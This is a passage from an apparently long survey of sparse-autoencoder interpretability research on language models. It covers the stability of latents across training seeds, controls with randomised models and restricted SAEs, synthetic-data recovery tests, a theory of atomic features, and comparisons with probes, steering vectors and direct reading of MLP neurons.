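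Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, fitted to an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, fitted to an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. The share of latents with no counterpart in any other SAE fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, it was still about 35 percent, and the curve that best fitted the results levelled off above zero.

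Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

The model and the text alone therefore don't determine the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features. Their result doesn't show that the unshared latents are wrong, because if a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, each run could find a different selection of real ones.

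In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near the average. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. They call the first group stable and the second unstable.

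The 0.75 does not contradict the 30 percent, because the two measurements have little in common.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| What has to match | Encoder row and decoder direction | Decoder direction |
| Figure | Share of latents shared between runs | Average reappearance rate over 95 runs |

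The share of latents that count as matched can depend heavily on the matching rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of the latents had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction, but only 1.7 percent passed the strict test on both encoder and decoder. Requiring exclusive partners seems to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues tried dropping or adding that requirement and found almost no difference, as did Paulo and Belrose.

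### How much the training recipe matters

Stability also depends on the SAE's activation function and the number of active latents. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all from SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
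| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. In TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents (a larger k) improved the reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which about 64 percent of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56 percent with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256, after training on a billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then settled at about 8 percent.

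A small change to the loss can have a large effect too. Jedryszek and Crook penalised the squared size of the SAE's weights on Pythia-70M. Among live latents, the share that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But in the SAE with 40 active latents, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this directly.

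A seed test therefore measures the effects of the training recipe as well as the model. It can show that a latent depends on the seed, but a stable latent may still be wrong, because every run may have the same error. If absorption lowers the loss, for instance, it can do so with any seed. The runs being compared also need to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed, which could explain some of the agreement that others had found between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

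### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents affect the model's predictions less than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable latents, and groups containing four times as many unstable latents. An unstable latent is active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for a stable one, so the larger groups more than offset the difference in frequency. Switching off the unstable latents still worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-token loss much less.

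Stable and unstable latents also have different descriptions. Among latents with good labelling scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32 percent of those of stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to phrases such as "so as to". Given only the descriptions of 100 latents, half of each kind, GPT-5 sorted 88 correctly.

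Although unstable latents rarely come back one by one, the space they span does. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has latents with these directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another has these:

(0.67, 0.67, 0.33), (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67), (0.33, −0.67, 0.67)

No latent in one SAE has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. But the two sets of latents span the same three-dimensional space.

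Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. An experiment on artificial data produced the same pattern. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

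When a latent fails to reappear in another run, the SAE may therefore have found the right region of activation space and divided it up arbitrarily. Concepts that lie on curves would have the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. It also does little to help anyone who wants to interpret latents one at a time, because they would be labeling a direction that the next run would not produce.

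Researchers may not need dozens of runs to spot these latents. *Neighbor Crowding* combines six statistics from a single run to predict stability with an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. A latent's activation frequency alone gives only 0.610. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of SAEs from many runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible latents and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents.

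### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

Heap and colleagues varied the model while keeping the SAE's design and the text fixed. They fitted TopK SAEs to the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and of four altered versions of these models.

| Version | Vectors for incoming tokens | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrices |
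| Randomised except for the embeddings | Trained | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well. The labelling scores of trained and randomised models differed more at the smallest sizes. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one this way.

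These results make sense because a random transformer still gives every occurrence of the word "lion" the same starting vector, which the residual stream carries forward. A latent for "lion" would then describe a real property of the activations and be easy to label, even though the model has learned nothing about lions. The noise control removes this regularity, and the labels stop working.

Trained models have the same regularity. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a model's activations stay very similar to those it computes for the latest token alone, and that SAEs are organised around the most common short sequences of tokens. Of the latents examined, 76 percent responded to at least one token presented without context.

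Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the random models' readable latents. One is that text is already a sparse combination of many features and random weights preserve this. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions are now the columns of WD, but z is unchanged, so an SAE may still be able to recover it.

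The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with known sparse features and, separately, Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs encoded the sparse data much more sparsely than the noise before the two inputs passed through the network, but the difference was small afterwards. The toy experiments partly support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a transformer.

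Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the randomised ones, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. This is −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's share of the latent's activity. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, while in randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy does not prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the noise control had high entropy at every depth.

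The experiment shows that average labelling scores and reconstruction are not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It does not show that SAEs find the same things in trained and random models, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the seed test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Many latents still had high labelling scores, but the share of stable latents was far lower than in the trained model. The SAE's design alone therefore does not explain the stability of latents in the trained GPT-2.

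Some latents can reappear across seeds without reflecting how the model combines its components, however. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies SAEs to a transformer that classifies jets of particles from collisions, and compares them with two controls. On an untrained version of the model, only 0.1 to 4.8 percent of latents reappeared with other seeds, although the SAEs left at most 3.7 percent of the variance unexplained. The other control used the trained model's activations but shuffled each of the 128 components separately across the data, which preserved each component's distribution but removed any relation between components. Up to 32 percent of latents reappeared in this case, because every run can easily find codes that follow single components.

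### Keeping part of the SAE random

Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and restricted the SAE. If the benchmarks measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, they reasoned, an SAE that can't learn properly should do much worse. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values;
- SAEs whose directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
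- SAEs whose encoder rows stayed random, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The restricted SAE's reported summary scores are 0.87 against 0.90 for labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test uses the one latent that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing test involves trying to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.

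No single restricted SAE achieved all of these scores. The table shows the BatchTopK results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different SAEs. The first had random directions and did poorly at editing, while the second had directions that could move a little and did worse at probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones is therefore too strong,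 but many of the gaps are surprisingly small.

The scales of the tests explain part of this. The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0 on the first part and about 1 on the second, so its average is about 0.5. In one test on Llama-3-8B, a restricted SAE that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The 0.554 for random directions is also close to the score for an edit that does nothing. Probing scores also start at 0.5, and the best of 73,728 latents may predict a concept fairly well by chance.

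The labelling score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both restrictions on the decoder leave the encoder free to learn, so good labels for these SAEs show only that the labelling test doesn't check the decoder's directions. The random encoder is the harder case, and its latents did score lower. Only about 30 percent of them scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

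The "soft-frozen decoder" SAE, whose directions stay close to their random start, is the most interesting of the three because it did well on reconstruction, labelling and editing. But it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r equals 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a direction at right angles to r. Training can set u freely, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature of the model. The best of 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit.

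Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The benchmarks are evidently not very sensitive to whether the directions are right. The researchers present this as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train the restricted versions alongside it.

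### Using data with a known answer

All these tests are indirect. With artificial activations, researchers can compare an SAE's latents directly with the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses such data to test whether SAEs that score better on a benchmark have better latents.

Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. These three still had an explained variance of about 0.67, which would seem acceptable for an SAE trained on a real model.

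In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred on about 6 percent of the examples and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common, since rare features add little to the average error.

TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three SAEs failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on every activation, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. They also argue that this advantage disappears on real activations, because the restricted TopK SAEs again came close to the fully trained one on the Gemma-2-2B benchmarks. This argument is weak, because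 they had just shown that the benchmarks don't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions, so the benchmarks can't show that TopK has lost its advantage.

In the seed test on GPT-2, JumpReLU latents were more reproducible than TopK latents at a similar number of active latents, but on the artificial data JumpReLU recovered far fewer true features. The two experiments used very different data, so they don't prove that stability and correctness conflict, but they show that choosing an SAE for its stability alone is risky.

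Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions include hierarchies and correlations. The similarity in the table is the cosine between each feature's true direction and the closest latent, averaged over the features.

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
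| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Explained variance ranks the four SAEs correctly at an L0 of 20 and almost correctly at 100. Its absolute level is misleading, because an SAE here that explained 80 percent of the variance still had latents that were mostly far from the true directions.

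The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these percentages depend on how researchers generate the data, which SAE they use and how they match latents to features, so none of them is a general recovery rate for SAEs. Even on the same data, the L0 that gives the best directions can differ from the L0 at which latents are active on the right examples. One counterexample in a synthetic test is enough to disprove the claim that good reconstruction guarantees recovery. But synthetic tests can't measure how many features an SAE has recovered from a language model, because the model's features may be distributed quite differently from the synthetic ones.

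### A theory in which SAEs do find the features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a more hopeful view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every activation from at most K of a fixed set of M directions, which they call atoms, and that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. The triangle of three directions from the background section would break the second assumption for K = 2, because its directions sum to zero.

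Peng and colleagues prove that if the atoms occur in every combination and their strengths vary enough, the atoms are essentially the only efficient description of the activations. No other dictionary can reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

They explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Somebody who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent one word for the pair, which saves a word each time. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, that person would need the new word plus another that removes the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once each also occurs alone.

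Real SAEs have too few latents and reconstruct activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m. An SAE with 32 times as many latents would then be sure to recover less than six times as many atoms, although simulated SAEs did much better than this.

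Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. If larger SAEs keep the atoms that smaller ones have found, many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the directions on one model and 69 percent on the other had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in each of the five larger SAEs.

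SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share the atoms that are common in both collections. Between 26 and 59 percent of the SAEs' directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a general latent that has split should eventually return as the SAE grows. If general and specific features are both atoms, a large enough SAE should recover both. In one example, Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best detected an initial "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs on which that latent was active.

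| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip in the middle disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active latents as the largest one. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting, which would make it easier to fix than if dictionary size caused it.

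### Weighing the theory against the negative results

The positive and negative results overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both find that SAEs learn common features first, but they disagree about how many of the less common ones a real SAE learns. The recovery principle applies only to a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs had one latent for every true feature, so a perfect dictionary with a perfect encoder would have left little or no error. The trained SAEs left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. This is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that ordinary training can stop far from the solutions the theorem describes.

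Caution is needed partly because an SAE is limited to its simple encoder, whereas Peng and colleagues' proof allows any rule for choosing the code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses an encoder of this kind and concludes that SAEs do not recover the true features in general. When features share dimensions, the encoder underestimates their strengths. In one example, it returns 0.2 and 0 for two overlapping features with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, but it returns the full strength of a feature that has a dimension to itself.

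The fact that latents persist across sizes is also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less from run to run. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or about 2 percent of a dictionary of 131,072 latents. All of these could be stable while most of the other 98 percent changed between runs.

Peng and colleagues' tests support the theory but don't rule out other explanations. SAEs of different sizes could also agree because they all pick up the same common words, as they seem to do on random transformers. Principal component analysis is a weak baseline here, and an untrained model would be a stronger one. Stability collapsed in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2, which is some evidence that learned structure matters. Embedding models also differ from the models in most SAE research because they summarise a whole text in one vector. Peng and colleagues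 suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

Some of Gerasimov and colleagues' figures already bear on the residual stream. At layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, 65 percent of latents were stable in SAEs with 16,384 latents and 59 percent in SAEs with 65,536, so the number of stable latents rose from about 10,700 to 38,500. Even in their worst case, a layer of Pythia-160M where the stable share dropped from 51 to 32 percent, the number more than doubled, as the theory would predict. However, these tests compared only SAEs of the same size and did not check whether the larger dictionaries contained the smaller ones' stable latents.

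## Other ways of reading a frozen model

An SAE is one of several tools that leave a model's weights unchanged. Researchers can also train a classifier on the activations, compare average activations, read individual neurons, or train another language model to describe an activation in words. Like an SAE, all of these describe the model in use, so freezing the model is no reason to choose an SAE over them.

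### Directions built from labelled examples

Researchers who already know which concept they want to find can collect texts with and without it and record the model's activations on both. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a direction and a threshold from these activations. It predicts that the concept is present when an activation's dot product with the direction exceeds the threshold. The difference in means, which needs no training, is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Researchers can use either direction to detect the concept, or to steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs.

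The two can differ even on the same data. Suppose a model has these activations on four reviews:

| Review | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is (1, 0). No threshold along that direction separates the reviews, whereas a probe with the direction (1, −1) does. The difference in means is better for steering here. Adding it to (2, 2) gives (3, 2), the activation of a positive review, but adding (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which matches none of the four reviews.

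An SAE's directions are fixed before the researcher uses any labels, so the researcher can only choose among them. This is a handicap when labels are plentiful, but it could help when they are scarce, because a classifier that chooses from a list of meaningful directions is less able to fit chance patterns in the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They made the classification task harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts. Classifiers built on SAE latents beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

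Comparisons between SAE classifiers and ordinary probes depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A classifier that uses only a passage's last activation may miss information that an SAE classifier gets by combining latents from the whole passage. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, the apparent advantage of these combined latents shrank when an ordinary probe also received a learned weighted average over all the tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this result with Gallifant and others' findings on Gemma models, which favoured SAE classifiers over last-token baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think the choice of baseline explains the whole disagreement, since both studies examined ways of combining tokens.

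SAEs have done no better at steering. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark of steering and concept detection on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods such as difference in means were best at detecting concepts. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) covers a narrower task, making a model answer in a chosen language. It scores whether the model writes in that language and whether the answer stays relevant, then combines the two scores with a harmonic mean. Scores of 90 and 30, for example, give 45 rather than the ordinary average of 60, so an irrelevant answer in the right language scores low. In most languages, the difference in means on the residual stream beat all the other methods, including prompting, which failed for some languages.

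On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the plain difference in means scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to the SAE. The selected settings used layer 20 for the plain direction and layer 25 for the SAE, and the two methods had different layers to choose from. Both settings used a strength of 5, although *CLaS-Bench* found that later layers need stronger steering.

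A short calculation shows what a fairer comparison could isolate. Since x = b_dec + W_dec z + e, averaging over each group of texts and subtracting gives

Δx = W_dec Δz + Δe

If the SAE version decodes the full difference between the average codes, it steers with W_dec Δz. At the same layer, that vector differs from the plain direction only by Δe, the part of the language difference that the SAE did not reconstruct. A large gap at one layer would suggest that the SAE missed information or that the method kept only some of the latents. If the two vectors come from different layers, the gap could have other causes.

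A high steering score is weak evidence of what a direction means, whichever method produced it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third. If a direction stood for a concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts.

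Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show what is possible, not how a typical latent behaves. Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural".

### Searching without labels

These comparisons all start from a known concept, where an SAE has least to offer. A probe for sentiment cannot reveal other concepts that the model represents but nobody thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that an SAE's reusable set of latents can help discover such concepts, citing a 2025 paper by Peng and others.

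Some experiments described earlier support the reply. Dimakopoulos and colleagues found directions linked to lost accuracy by scanning a whole dictionary, and Bhalla and colleagues came across a group of latents for degrees of uncertainty. In both cases the SAE gave the researchers something specific to examine.

Discovery also requires less of an SAE than a full description of the model does. A researcher can check a promising latent by other means, even if the dictionary is incomplete or would have differed in another training run. An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret, because the concept may lack a latent or a more specific latent may have absorbed it. Successful searches also do not show that an SAE finds more than another unsupervised method would. Researchers have developed two serious alternatives since 2025.

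### Reading the neurons themselves

One alternative is to go back to the model's own neurons. In many current language models, an MLP neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector, w. From the activation x it computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a times w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If g·x is 4 and u·x is 2, then a is about 7.9. If u·x is −2 instead, a is about −7.9, and the neuron pushes the stream the opposite way. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often study them separately.

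In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire revived the case for interpreting individual neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. The standard example is a neuron for both cat faces and car fronts in the image classifier Inception v1. Cammarata attributes such neurons to architectural problems that made the model's later layers overflow. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a neuron covering many kinds of car in small versions divided into neurons for particular kinds in larger ones. Superposition would instead predict that small versions pack unrelated things together.

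In this account, much of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start with one function and extend to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but they studied a one-layer model with older tools, so the difference may reflect the model, the method, or both. Cammarata adds that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what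 counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the next-token loss by 2.9 percent.

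To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases by function. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Research agents (AI systems that run their own experiments) then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time, but the test used random text for comparison, which can hide descriptions that are too broad, as in the "don't stop" example.

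In a more demanding simulation test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. However, they still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons, and their descriptions worked best for strong activations.

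All the sparsity figures came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) therefore tested 23 open models, measuring how many neurons per token each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased.

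| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on average. Most SAEs have at most a few hundred active latents at one place in the model, though they often increase the loss more. Even if every neuron has a clear function, explaining a single token would still involve a great many of them.

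In their test of Qwen3.6, Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. Some of the selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router, which can send similar tokens to the same expert. When inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. Nobody has yet reported that check for Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

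Particular behaviours need far fewer parts than complete predictions do. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they built a method for tracing circuits through them. This is consistent with the large counts above, because a circuit for one behaviour can leave out everything else the model computes on the same token.

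Another test examines what neurons write rather than what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. One of their examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

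This neuron is polysemantic by the older definition because it responds to unrelated inputs, though it has a single function when judged by its output. The 1 percent figure is therefore consistent with the earlier observation that neurons fire on unrelated texts. A researcher still couldn't tell from this neuron whether the text was a password cracker or a Gospel, but would learn something useful about why the model produced "John".

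Shone and Dunlap answered two other objections to interpreting neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, its meaning usually stayed roughly the same, which suggests that layers share a set of directions. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Neurons are part of the model, but reading their outputs requires a separate tool. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens (Jacobian lens), which estimates how a small change to an activation affects the model's later computation, averaged over many token positions. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), a report on an improved version, notes that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and describes filtering spurious tokens out of the readings. A neuron's apparent meaning can therefore still depend partly on the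 tool.

Most of this argument concerns MLP layers, whereas many SAEs read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the two to differ, because the stream has more need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, a model could have interpretable neurons and a residual stream with no readable axes. Neurons can show what the MLP layers wrote to the stream, but attention heads also write to it, and neither the neurons nor the heads give a short description of the sum.

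The case for an SAE may be weaker on MLP layers. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises Cammarata's essay as also finding that SAEs mostly recovered copies of existing neurons, but warns that the summary may contain mistakes. By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE recovered most of the neurons' output vectors poorly in their transformer, though that model was tiny and designed to be sparse.

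Neurons have a practical advantage when a developer trains a model further, because each neuron keeps its place in the network and researchers can compare it directly with the same neuron in the original model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also selected neurons to detect harmful text, without training on labels. These detectors beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

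### Turning activations into text

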